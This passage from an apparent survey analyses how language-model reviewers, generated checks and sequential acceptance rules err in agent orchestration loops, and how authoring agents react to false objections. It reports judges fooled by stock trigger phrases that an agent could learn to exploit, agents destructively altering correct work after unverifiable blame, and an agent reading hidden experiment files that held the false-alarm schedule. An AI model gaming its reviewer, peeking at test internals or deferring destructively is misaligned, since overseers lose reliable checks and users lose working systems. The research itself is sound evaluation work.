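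Stronger models sometimes make fewer errors as reviewers. With the fullest prompt and audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. But model size was a poor predictor of reviewer accuracy in Guo and colleagues' comparison, and in Mahmud's test Haiku made far fewer false rejections than GPT-5.4.

### Checks that a model writes

If running code is the best evidence, the orchestrator could ask a model to write the acceptance check. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on this job across 222 tasks, such as calling the right tools, changing a bank customer's records or repairing software. Each model saw what a check's author would see and wrote a program that returned pass or fail. Yin and colleagues then ran each program on hidden solutions, including valid alternatives and deliberate attempts to cheat. They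 took the labels for these solutions from the original benchmarks' checkers, after removing 45 tasks whose checkers were faulty.

The generated checks accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions, depending on the model, and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, accepting 67% of valid solutions and rejecting 95% of invalid ones. The checks did best on tool calls. On tasks that changed stored data, they accepted only 28% of valid solutions on average.

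False rejections cluster on particular tasks, which an average fr does not show. In the detailed records for nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to their task. In a separate batch, about a third of GPT-6 Astra's checks rejected every solution. Retrying cannot get past such a check, so the loop would run until it reached its cap. At an fr of 33%, the formula for independent attempts would instead predict about one and a half tries for each correct solution to pass.

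Yin and colleagues inspected 16 of the faulty checks and found conditions that the task did not impose, like the invented requirements in code reviews. In one banking task, the check's list of allowed tools omitted a permitted query for looking up a customer's past disputes, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tested its check, but its sample solution did not use that query either, and the test never reached a pass.

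In all 16 cases, the model had either tested only solutions that fitted its own assumptions or never confirmed that a valid solution would pass. An orchestrator should therefore confirm that a generated check accepts at least one complete, correct solution, and preferably a second that works differently, before relying on it. Yin and colleagues recommend such tests but did not measure how much they help.

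### Judges that lean towards accepting

In mathematics, language-model reviewers often show the opposite imbalance, accepting a larger share of wrong answers than they reject of correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of the automatic checkers that provide rewards when developers train language models. In one of those studies, a language model judging answers to MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A checker that compared answers by fixed rules accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Such rejections typically occur when a program fails to recognise two ways of writing the same number.

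The judges in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also erred toward accepting answers, passing about half of the wrong ones to the same problems. But some reviewers of mathematics erred toward rejecting them. Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes. In Tanveer's pilot, Gemini also rejected its correct olympiad solutions at a higher rate than it accepted its wrong ones.

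Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to accept bad work or reject good work depends on what it tests and who built it, rather than on whether it is a program or a model. Ordinary unit tests often accept defective programs because they cover too few inputs. But when language models wrote tests for software repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

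The voting rule can also change the balance between precision and recall. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that, for judges of written proofs, requiring unanimity gave higher precision, while majority voting gave higher recall.

Some judges also accept work for reasons unrelated to its quality. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, single symbols or stock opening phrases such as "Thought process" led Llama-3-70B to approve wrong responses 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. An agent that adapts to its reviewer could learn to use such triggers.

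### One author, different reviewers

Suppose the author from the running example, who is right 80% of the time, delivers work to reviewers with some of these measured error rates. Bayes' rule then gives very different beliefs after the same verdict:

| Reviewer and task | fr | fa | Belief after a pass | Belief after a rejection | L/W for which the verdict matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrag's six models, short programs, adjudicated labels | 5.9% | 0.8% | 99.8% | 19% | 0.24 to 470 |
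| GPT-4.1, Verilog, verdict first | 58.8% | 1.8% | 98.9% | 71% | 2.4 to 94 |
| GPT-4.1, Verilog, reason first | 19.3% | 8.8% | 97% | 46% | 0.85 to 37 |
| Checks written by GPT-6 Astra, agent tasks | 32.6% | 5.4% | 98% | 58% | 1.4 to 50 |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 91% | 49% | 1.0 to 10 |

Suppose an orchestrator must accept or refuse a Verilog module that GPT-4.1 has rejected. If shipping a defect is twice as bad as withholding a good result, the orchestrator should accept the module if GPT-4.1 gave its verdict before its reasons, and refuse it if the reasons came first. If a defect is 20 times as bad, a single pass from any code reviewer in the table is enough to accept the work, but a single pass from the mathematics judge is not. In a revision loop with r at 0.5 and d at 0.2, a rejection from verdict-first GPT-4.1 leaves the orchestrator's belief that the work is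 correct almost exactly at the point where revision stops helping.

Whether a reviewer tends to accept bad work or reject good work therefore depends on the task, the prompt and the evidence, so no default acceptance threshold is safe to reuse across them. As with the reward models described earlier, error rates also depend on which model produced the work. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a reviewer without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

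## Estimating a reviewer's errors and setting the threshold

Published error rates do not carry over to a new task or prompt, so an orchestrator's designer has to measure fa and fr on their own tasks, often with only a few dozen labelled cases. A sample that small leaves a wide range of possible error rates. The designer can allow for that range when setting the threshold, or use a method that limits one of the error rates directly.

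### How many labelled cases are enough

Suppose the reviewer rejects every defective piece in a labelled sample. If fa were 5%, the chance of such a clean result on n separate defective tasks would be 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. A clean result on 59 tasks therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that fa is at most 5%. For a limit a and a risk δ of being wrong, the number of tasks is

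n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − a)

One false acceptance in the sample raises the requirement by more than half. Finding the defects also takes more labelling when the author is good. At 95% confidence, the numbers are:

| Limit on fa | Defective tasks, no errors seen | Defective tasks, one error seen | Tasks to label if the author is right 80% of the time | Tasks to label if the author is right 95% of the time |
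|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 70 | 280 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 145 | 580 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 295 | 1,180 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1,495 | 5,980 |

The last two columns assume that no errors appear. Planting defects would avoid most of this labelling, but reviewers often accept planted defects at a different rate from natural ones.

The sample size can change the decision. Suppose the author is right 80% of the time and the reviewer has an fr of 15%. After 59 clean results, fa is at most 5%, so the odds that work is correct after a pass are at least 68 to 1. After 20 clean results, fa could be as high as 14%, and the odds could be as low as 24 to 1. If a shipped defect is 50 times as bad as a withheld good result, only the larger sample guarantees odds high enough to accept work that passes. An orchestrator that wants the lowest average loss rather than a guarantee can use its best estimate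 of fa instead of the upper limit.

### Counting tasks instead of runs

These sample sizes assume separate tasks. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, show that repeated runs of the same task can make an estimate look more precise than it is. They tested reviewers on an airline customer-service agent, with four runs of each of 20 tasks. The labels came mainly from a program that compared the final database with the correct one. A language-model judge passed 4 of the 42 failing runs, an fa of 10%. If each run counts as a separate case, the upper limit is about 20%. But all four false acceptances came from one task, and a task's four runs usually had the same outcome. The 42 runs are therefore equivalent to roughly 11 tasks with one false acceptance, which raises the upper limit to about 37%.

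The same experiment included a second reviewer, an action check that compared the agent's actions with a reference solution. The action check had an fa of 21% and an fr of 12%, while the judge had an fa of 10% and an fr of 21%. Their J values are almost the same (0.67 and 0.69), but they tend to make opposite mistakes. For an author who is right 80% of the time, the judge would give the lower one-shot loss if L is more than about 3.3 times W, and the action check would give the lower loss if L is less than that. With only 20 tasks, the difference between the reviewers could be due to chance. Where false acceptances do a lot of harm, Wang and Qi recommend setting a separate upper limit on fa instead of relying on one overall measure of agreement with the labels.

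### When to buy another review

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a way to test items one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. His test can be applied to repeated reviews of one piece of work. It tracks the likelihood ratio, Λ, the probability of the verdicts so far if the work is correct divided by their probability if it is defective. In the running example (fr = 0.15, fa = 0.20), each pass multiplies Λ by 4.25 and each rejection multiplies it by 0.1875. The orchestrator accepts the work if Λ reaches an upper boundary A, refuses it if Λ falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise requests another review.

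To accept about a share α of defective work at most, and refuse about a share β of correct work at most, the boundaries are

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

The reason is that any series of verdicts ending in acceptance is at least A times as likely for correct work as for defective work. The share of defective work that gets accepted is therefore at most 1/A of the share of correct work that does. With α at 5% and β at 10%, A is 18 and B is about 0.105:

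| Verdicts so far | Λ | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pass | 4.25 | Review again |
| 2 passes | 18.1 | Accept |
| 1 rejection | 0.19 | Review again |
| 2 rejections | 0.04 | Refuse |
| 1 pass, 1 rejection | 0.80 | Review again |
| 3 passes, 1 rejection | 14.4 | Review again |
| 4 passes, 1 rejection | 61 | Accept |

This rule accepts 4.5% of defective work, refuses 3.4% of correct work and needs three reviews on average. A majority vote over five reviews has similar error rates (5.8% and 2.7%) but takes about 3.5 reviews on average, even if the orchestrator stops as soon as one verdict has a majority.

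Wald's boundaries fix the error rates but don't account for the cost of a review. An orchestrator that knows its losses can instead calculate the value of the next review. Suppose L is 10 times W and the 80% author's work has passed once, and so has a 94.4% chance of being correct. Accepting it now has an expected loss of 0.56W. With a second review, and refusal if the work fails it, the expected loss is 0.25W, so the review is worth doing if it costs less than about 0.30W. After two passes, the odds that the work is correct are 72 to 1. A rejection would lower them only to 13.5 to 1, still above L/W, so a third review could not change the decision by itself and is worth nothing.

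Both calculations assume that reviews are independent and that the reviewer's error rates are known. If the reviewer always repeated its first verdict, as Mahmud's reviewers usually did, the boundaries above would let through 20% of defects, four times the target. If the estimate of fa is wrong and the true value is 30%, the rule accepts about 12% of defective work. If J is close to zero, each review barely changes Λ, so the orchestrator keeps requesting more.

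### Limiting false alarms during a run

A long agent run produces a series of scores that depend on each other in unknown ways, so the orchestrator cannot combine them by multiplying fixed ratios. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled runs to limit how often the orchestrator aborts a run that would have succeeded.

A reviewer scores the run after every step. E-valuator fits a simple statistical model to one set of labelled runs to estimate how many times more common a given series of scores is among failing runs than among successful ones. The orchestrator aborts the run if this ratio ever exceeds a cut-off. To set the cut-off, E-valuator records the highest ratio reached by each successful run in a second labelled set, then chooses a value above nearly all of them. Because a successful run triggers a false alarm only if its highest ratio exceeds the cut-off,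 this limits false alarms however long the run is.

The sample-size formula applies here too, but to successful runs. With 59 successful runs, the cut-off is the highest ratio any of them reached, and we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of future successful runs will trigger an alarm. With fewer than 59, no finite cut-off gives that guarantee, so the orchestrator never aborts.

The guarantee limits how many successful runs are stopped, but not how many failing runs continue to the end. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed E-valuator to stop up to 40% of successful runs. It stopped 31% of them, along with 78% of failing runs. Stopping a run whenever the reviewer's raw score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of failing runs, but also stopped 60% of successful ones.

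It is less clear whether such stops are worthwhile. On competition mathematics problems, early stopping cut token use to 84% of the original, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, so tokens per correct answer fell by only about 2%. The guarantee also requires future runs to resemble the labelled ones, so a new agent, reviewer or mix of tasks requires new labels.

### Accepting once the evidence is strong enough

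Limiting false acceptances is harder because each review in the loop is another chance to accept bad work. One solution is for the orchestrator to keep an evidence value that starts at 1 and, if the work is bad, does not grow on average. If it accepts only when the value reaches 1/α, its chance of ever accepting bad work is at most α, however many times it checks. The same reasoning shows that a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how they decide when to stop.

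Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, apply this to tasks that the authoring agent cannot solve. They first collect defective programs that scored well on the tests the orchestrator can see. The evidence value then grows only if a new program scores well compared with these failures. In their experiment, 24 of the 170 collected failures had passed all 30 visible tests, so even a perfect score multiplied the value by only 1.56. A program therefore needed six perfect scores in a row to reach the value of 10 required for a 10% limit.

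A small coding model made ten attempts at each task, and 70 hidden tests determined which programs were correct. With the 10% limit, the rule accepted nothing on the 30 tasks that the model never solved. It accepted a program on 77% of the 148 tasks that the model solved at least once, and all of those programs were correct. A rule that accepted a program once its score was high and stable did so on 23% of the unsolved tasks. Zero errors in 30 tasks is just enough evidence to support a 10% limit, but not enough for 5%.

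On one unsolved task, the model's programs scored 0.967 on all ten attempts. Each score multiplied the evidence by about 1.19, bringing it to 5.5 by the last attempt. Four more attempts with the same score would have taken it past 10, and the orchestrator would have accepted a defective program. The guarantee assumes that, whatever has happened so far, the next score on an unsolvable task is no more likely to be high than a random score from the collected failures. That assumption fails when a model keeps submitting programs with the same flaw, because the next score is then almost certain to be as high as the last.

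*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) covers the case where the author adapts to its reviewer. In its protocol, a language model defends a fixed claim while a person checks details of it. If a check passes a false claim with probability at most q, each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/q. The person rejects the claim after one failed check and accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/δ. The probability of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, even if the rounds are not independent and the model chooses its answers to win approval.

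If q is 20%, each pass multiplies the evidence by 5, so two passes are enough for a δ of 5%. If the person carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time, the bound on the probability of a false pass rises to 28%, and acceptance requires three passes. With the running example's reviewer, requiring two passes with no rejection refuses 28% of correct work, compared with 3.4% under Wald's rule.

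The protocol works only if q holds after every possible exchange. An fa measured on past work can't guarantee that, because the author may since have found defects that the reviewer misses. Zhang and colleagues get their bound from the task itself. To test a conference schedule, for example, the person checks one randomly chosen requirement each time, such as whether a speaker's two sessions overlap. If only one of ten requirements fails, a random check misses it 90% of the time, so acceptance takes 29 passes, and checking all ten in turn would be quicker. Random checks save effort when a defect breaks many requirements. If there are a thousand requirements and any defect would break at least a third of them, eight random checks are enough.

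The limit also applies only to one fixed claim. A revised version starts a new review with its own 5% risk. If an author submits ten defective versions and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 40%.

### Consulting a costlier check

The orchestrator may also be able to consult something better than its usual reviewer, such as a person or a full test suite. Suppose the better check costs h and is always right. Consulting it is then cheaper than either accepting or refusing the work when

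h/W < b < 1 − h/L

With h set to 1, the range of beliefs in which the orchestrator should consult is:

| Defect loss L | Withholding loss W | Consult if b is between |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 and 0.90 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 and 0.99 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.50 and 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1 | never |

The middle region exists only if both errors cause large losses compared with the check. If W is no more than h, the orchestrator should refuse doubtful work, however harmful a defect would be. In the running example, the orchestrator's belief that the work is good is 0.94 after a pass and 0.43 after a rejection. If both losses are 10, it should accept work that passes and consult on work that fails. If L is 100, it should consult in both cases, so the first review doesn't change the decision.

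In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) derive this three-way rule for calibrated scores. They also test an adaptive version on small Sudoku puzzles, where a model fills in one digit at a time. With the resource-intensive check at every step, the model solved 44.2% of puzzles, using an average of 5.3 checks per puzzle. With the adaptive rule, it solved 43.1% using an average of 2.9, and with the scores alone it solved 33.6%.

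The adaptive version does not need calibrated scores. It keeps an accept threshold and a reject threshold on the reviewer's score, and adjusts them whenever the costly check reveals the truth. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, use the same updates with several cheap reviewers, and learn which reviewer to use as the work changes. If a defective piece scored above the accept threshold, the threshold rises by

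η(1 − α)/q

If a defective piece scored below the threshold, the threshold falls by ηα/q, where α is the target for fa, η is a step size, and q is now the probability that the orchestrator would have consulted on that piece. The rises and falls balance when a share α of defective work scores above the threshold. Correct pieces move the reject threshold in the same way, using a target for fr.

The orchestrator always consults in the middle region, so the probability of consulting, q, is 1 there. Above the accept threshold it consults on a random sample, perhaps 10% of pieces, so q is 0.1. With a target of 20% and a step size of 0.01, a defect found above the threshold raises the threshold by 0.08, while a defect found in the middle region lowers it by 0.002. The first adjustment is larger partly because each sampled piece represents ten pieces above the threshold.

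Without the random checks, the orchestrator would find only defects that scored below the accept threshold. Each one would lower the threshold, until the orchestrator accepted nearly everything it did not reject. Similarly, a designer who labels only rejected work would estimate fa as zero, because rejected work contains no false acceptances. Random checks fix both problems but are inefficient. In the running example, it takes 18 checks of passed work, on average, to find one defect.

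Both papers prove that fa and fr stay below their targets plus an allowance that shrinks as labels accumulate. The proof assumes nothing about the tasks or the reviewer, but the allowance shrinks slowly. For a single reviewer, with 10% random checks and 95% confidence, the allowance is more than 50 percentage points after 300 defective pieces and still about 10 points after 10,000.

Error rates on short streams can therefore end up far from their targets. In one of Hajihashemi and Shen's tests, on 400 competition mathematics problems with up to five candidate answers each, the target for both error rates was 20%. The adaptive rule had an fa of 77% with a single small reviewer and 58% with a somewhat larger one. Their method met both targets, with an fa of 16% and an fr of 19%, and consulted the costly check on a fifth of answers. It used agreement between candidate answers as a second signal,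 so the choice of reviewer explains only part of the improvement.

The costly check in that test was GPT-4o, so the measured errors are disagreements with another model. The guarantee is also an average over all the work, as Kiyani and colleagues point out. A reviewer with an overall fa of 5% could still pass most defects of one kind.

### When the measurements expire

A reviewer can stop working without any visible error. Wang and Qi found this in their company's platform, where a language model scored the variety of training data and was supposed to mark down sets dominated by a few tasks. In the deployed setup, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly 0.25 in all 40 trials, however unbalanced the data. Two larger models, given identical inputs, did respond to the imbalance. Wang and Qi exposed the failure by removing all information about imbalance from the prompt and checking whether the scores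 changed. They treat earlier measurements as invalid after any change of model or settings, and suggest keeping a fixed labelled set for retesting the reviewer.

A fixed set can reveal only changes in the reviewer, so the orchestrator also needs random checks of current work to detect changes in the author or the tasks. If fa rose from 5% to 20% in the running example, 100 checks of passed work would find 5.6 defects on average instead of 1.4.

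Small changes also add up over a loop. Cho and Sun prove that if the distribution of scores shifts by ε from the one used for calibration, their limit on false acceptance can grow by a factor of

(1 + Mε)^T

where M is the largest multiplier a single score can give and T is the number of rounds. With the multiplier of 1.56 from their experiment, a shift of 5 percentage points and ten rounds, a 10% limit becomes 21%.

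Revision alone can cause such a shift, because the defects that survive it may be harder for the reviewer to catch. The labelled sample should therefore include versions from every round in which the orchestrator might accept the work.

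## Experiments on authors who receive wrong objections

Four studies measured how often authors spoil correct work, and three also measured how often they repair defective work. Zhang asked models to reconsider their own answers. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) told coding agents, sometimes falsely, that verification had failed. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) used simulated users who complained about both good and bad work. Mao and colleagues blamed agents for problems that the agents' work had not caused.

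| Experiment | Message to the author | Damage rate, d | Repair rate, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, six examples | Check your answer again | 1.4–19% | 21–48% |
| Cuadron and Gupta, same conversation | Verification failed | 1.4–1.7% | 29–38% |
| Cuadron and Gupta, new conversation | Verification failed | 3.5–11% | 13–17% |
| Bui, unfinished code | Complaints, some of them valid | 13% | 56% |
| Bui, finished reports | Complaints, some of them valid | 55% | 96% |
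| Mao and colleagues, 14 models | Your work caused this problem | 12.5–60% | not tested |

The damage rates differ by a factor of more than 40. Much of the difference probably comes from how forceful the message is and whether the author can check it.

### A request to reconsider

Zhang's prompts contained no objection. The standard one asked the model to double-check its reasoning and keep its answer unless the question contradicted it. Six of the 82 combinations of model and task show how the two rates interact with initial accuracy:

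| Model and task | Correct at first | d | r | Repairs per spoiled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, yes-or-no reading questions | 86% | 1.4% | 21% | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no reading questions | 89% | 5.4% | 35% | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, word problems | 17% | 19% | 35% | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, word problems | 80% | 4.2% | 48% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, causal inference | 67% | 3.3% | 40% | 6.0 |
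| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, causal inference | 64% | 3.4% | 26% | 4.3 |

Both Llama models corrected 35% of their wrong answers, but revising lowered the accuracy of the larger one, which had far more right answers that revision could make wrong.

Zhang tested only equal weights for spoiling a correct answer and failing to fix a wrong one. The last column shows how much the weights would have to change to reverse the result. Revision raises Olmo's accuracy, but Olmo should keep its first answers if spoiling a correct answer is more than 2.4 times as bad as the other error.

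Zhang tested 11 models on the reading questions with five wordings of the request, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it least. As the pressure to switch increased, the number of correct answers that models changed to wrong ones grew faster than the number of wrong answers they corrected.

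An orchestrator could instead ask for a revision only when it is likely to help. Zhang trained classifiers, called gates, to predict when a revision would help from information available with the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal inference, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate blocked the useful revisions, so accuracy stayed at 56.1%. Zhang also had a procedure choose between never revising, always revising and using the gate for each of the 82 combinations. In 10 of them, its choice did worse than never revising. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory, because it cannot be confirmed from the surviving records that every gate was tested on fresh examples.

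### A bare report of failure

Cuadron and Gupta built 280 chains of 20 coding requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request builds on the code the agent left after the previous one, and hidden tests check every submission. With no feedback, ten models completed an average of 51% of the chains.

The experimenters then told agents that verification had failed, without saying why, and allowed one round of repair. When the whole chain ran in a single conversation, five models repaired about a third to a half of their failures. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the code had been right the first time.

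GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 46% of its failures when the message named the failing tests, compared with 30% after the bare message. When the bare message was repeated, the model took about three rounds to reach the same repair rate, and 46% of the failures remained unrepaired after eight rounds.

In the benchmark's standard version, every request starts a new conversation, so the agent has to repair its code without the conversation in which it wrote it. The bare message raised the share of completed chains by 1 to 22 percentage points across the ten models, but it also raised the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke by 3 to 9 points. The increase in breakage was statistically clear for four of the ten models. Cuadron and Gupta attribute it to the agent having to relearn the code before repairing it. Naming the failing tests made repairs more common here too, but also more disruptive.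 For Claude Opus 5.5, a repair round broke a protected test 12% of the time with the names and 7% without them.

### When the failure report is false

To test an unreliable signal, Cuadron and Gupta sent the same message after correct submissions in 100 of the chains, with a probability between 10% and 50%. In the single-conversation version, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra changed their code after about 99% of these false alarms but broke it after only 1.4% and 1.7%, respectively.

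If each false alarm has a 1.5% chance of breaking the code, ten false alarms have a 14% chance of breaking it at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 60% of the chains with a reliable signal and 44% with no signal. When half of its correct submissions triggered an alarm, it completed 47% and used a third of its model calls responding to false alarms. When one correct submission in ten triggered an alarm, it completed 58%.

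A reviewer that rejects half of all correct work is realistic. In the same study, ten models reviewed finished implementations, and the three strictest rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. None of the ten had a J above 0.15.

False alarms did more harm when the repair round started a new conversation. In the runs that had finished, a false alarm led the model to break a passing test 3.5% to 11.4% of the time, depending on the model and the alarm rate. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 76% of the chains with a reliable signal and 69% with no signal. When half of its correct submissions triggered an alarm, it completed 67%, so the false alarms cancelled all the benefit of the true ones.

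An accident in the first version of this experiment suggests that agents edit less when they have reason to doubt the alarm. The agents could open the folder that held the schedule of false alarms, and GPT-5.6 Sol read some of its files in 13% to 19% of attempts. It left its code unchanged after 11.3% of false alarms, compared with 1.4% when the experimenters hid the files and repeated the runs.

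### An accusation the author cannot check

CAVE-BENCH, the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, puts much more pressure on the author. Its 365 tasks cover coding, websites, social media, files, server management and financial transactions. In 172 of them, the agent takes over work that is already correct and records of why it is correct. In the other 193, the agent first does the work itself, and the run counts only if the result meets the task's completion condition.

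The designers defined correctness as a fixed set of later events that must succeed, such as 60 secure connections to a website. All of them succeed with the correct work in place. After the agent responds to the accusation, a program replays the same events on whatever the agent left, and the work counts as damaged if any event fails.

The agent is told that its work caused a new problem, but not what to change. This accusation may come from a teammate, a forged security notice, a misleading log, the project's instruction file or doubts in the agent's own notes. The evidence that would refute it is always somewhere the agent cannot look, such as a provider's dashboard. The right response is to keep the work and ask for the missing evidence.

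The 14 models, running in the coding tool Claude Code, damaged the work in 37% of runs overall. The rate was 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5, 20% for Claude Opus 5, 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 60% each for MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen-3.5-9B. The surrounding software also affected the rate. Grok 4.5 damaged the work in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode, while MiniMax-M3 did so in 42% of runs in Claude Code and 30% in Hermes.

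Weaker models usually accepted the blame and then made the destructive change, as Qwen-3.5-9B did in 95% of its damaging runs. Stronger models damaged work less often, but when they did, they had often found and cited the evidence supporting it. This happened in 59% of Claude Sonnet 5's damaging runs. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the current one would disable secure connections to a website, and then removed it. A language model judged whether agents had accepted blame and whether they had used the evidence. Its labels matched those of human experts in 85% and 88% of the runs they checked, respectively.

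Persistence can also lead an author to accept weaker evidence. A checkout service allowed 64 simultaneous connections because an earlier limit of five had caused false out-of-stock messages. A teammate insisted that a policy capped the number at eight. Claude Opus 5 at first refused to change the limit without seeing the policy. When the teammate repeated the claim and cited a section number, Opus treated this as proof, cut the limit to eight and rewrote the project records to match. About 85% of later events failed. Claude Sonnet 5 received the same messages and kept the limit at 64.

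Across all models, agents damaged the work in 18% of runs when the only doubt came from their own notes, 31% after a mild challenge, 42% after direct blame and 47% when the accuser repeated the charge. The rate was 17% when the concern was worded neutrally and 46% when it invoked an authority. These conditions used different tasks, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

An agent in a review loop usually receives the objection just after finishing the work, and agents still damaged work they had recently verified. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged 18% of the work it had just completed, compared with 6% of the work it inherited. The four weakest models damaged a larger share of inherited work, perhaps because their own work could count as damaged only on tasks they had been able to do.

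### Demanding evidence before an edit

Mao and colleagues tried three defences with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. The first, an evidence rule in the agent's instructions, required new, checkable evidence in the workspace before the agent reversed or deleted verified work. The second enforced this rule in software by blocking destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed the request. The third applied the same block only when the recent conversation looked like a false confession or a failure to use the evidence.

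| Defence | Runs with damage | Runs in which the agent accepted blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 39% |
| Evidence rule in the instructions | 13% | 17% |
| Block on destructive actions | 12% | 23% |
| Block triggered by warning signs | 11% | 19% |

The written rule did nearly as well as the blocks, and an orchestrator can add it without changing any software. But every accusation in CAVE-BENCH is false, so an agent that ignored all objections would get a perfect score. The results don't measure how many valid repairs these defences would prevent. A rule that accepts only evidence from the workspace could block a necessary correction when the proof of a real defect is outside it.

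### Holding firm without ignoring real defects

Bui's experiments measure both errors, and assign a separate cost to each. Suppose a share q of the objections is mistaken. In the notation used here, the expected loss per objection is

q × d × (cost of breaking good work) + (1 − q)(1 − r) × (cost of missing a real defect)

In a review loop, q is the believed probability that a rejected piece is correct. A defence that lowers d always helps if r stays the same or rises. If r falls, whether the defence is worthwhile depends on q and the two costs.

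In Bui's method, the agent writes a private checklist of its main claims about the work, its evidence for each and its confidence before it reads the reply. If the reply is vague and the claims are strong, the agent keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the reply is specific, the agent checks for the alleged fault and changes the work only if it finds it. In one session, a user complained vaguely about a login feature that passed all 153 tests. The ordinary agent apologised, rewrote the feature and broke three tests. The agent with a checklist kept the code and asked what was wrong.

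Bui tested five Gemini models on finished reports and four on code that was still in progress:

| Setting | Correct work spoiled (d) | Real defects repaired (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished reports, no checklist | 55% | 96% |
| Finished reports, checklist | 12% | 92% |
| Unfinished code, no checklist | 13% | 56% |
| Unfinished code, checklist only when unsure | 11% | 46% |
| Unfinished code, checklist every time | 12% | 39% |

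On reports, the method worked almost exactly as intended, though only 25 of the 100 trials involved a real defect. On unfinished code, it barely reduced damage, and it made repairs less common. Bui highlights a gain for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose repair rate rose from 52% to 74% with the selective checklist, but the average repair rate across the four models fell.

In another experiment, a simulated reviewer challenged one requirement of each finished patch. Across four models, the full checklist reduced the share of mistaken complaints after which a working requirement broke from 14% to 7%. But it also raised the share of valid bug reports that led to no edit from 26% to 44%, with an increase for every model. If half of the complaints were mistaken and every edit after a valid report fixed the defect, the checklist would be worthwhile only if breaking good work were at least about three times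 as bad as missing a defect. Some edits surely failed, so the true break-even point may be lower. For three of the four models, a larger share of patches passed all the hidden tests after the review with the checklist than without it.

The share of mistaken complaints matters as much as the costs. In a test on financial questions, the smaller models' first answers were often wrong, and more than 70% of the replies contained a helpful correction. The checklist lowered these models' pass rates from 66–74% to 20–52% because they defended their wrong answers.

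Telling an author to be stubborn has a similar drawback. On difficult exam questions, Bui tried four increasingly insistent prompts. The models resisted more mistaken hints as the prompts became stronger, but they also rejected more valid ones. The checklist matched or beat the best of these prompts on the average of the two success rates.

### Why an objection can outweigh earlier evidence

The timing of the checklist may help explain why agents spoil correct reports. They spoiled 45% of them when they wrote the checklist after reading the complaint, compared with 12% when they wrote the same checklist beforehand. In a separate test, models judged whether a patch met its requirements but did not edit it. A complaint with no details lowered their confidence by about the same amount whether or not the requirement was met. The models treated the complaint as evidence of a defect, even though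 it gave them no information about whether the patch was good.

Contextual drag, a model's tendency to produce errors similar to those already in its context (all the text it can see while working), may be part of the explanation. A false objection adds a wrong diagnosis to the context, and the model may then base its revision on it. One of Bui's sessions fits this account. An agent had met all six of its goals and rightly ignored a vague complaint, but in its next checklist it cited that complaint as evidence that the work needed revision. After another complaint, it rewrote the work and lost five of the six goals. The CAVE-BENCH results also fit, since damage was most common, at 54% of runs, when the accusation was part of the project's instructions.

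Cuadron and Gupta found that clearing the conversation and restarting without a failure message did not help, although it should have if drag caused all the damage. False alarms did more harm in new conversations, perhaps because clearing the context also removed the agent's memory of why its code was right. However, the broken code stayed in the project after a restart, so the test did not remove every error from the agent's view. Much of the damage could also come from agents deferring to the person complaining, and none of these experiments separates deference from drag.

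### From users' complaints to reviewers' objections

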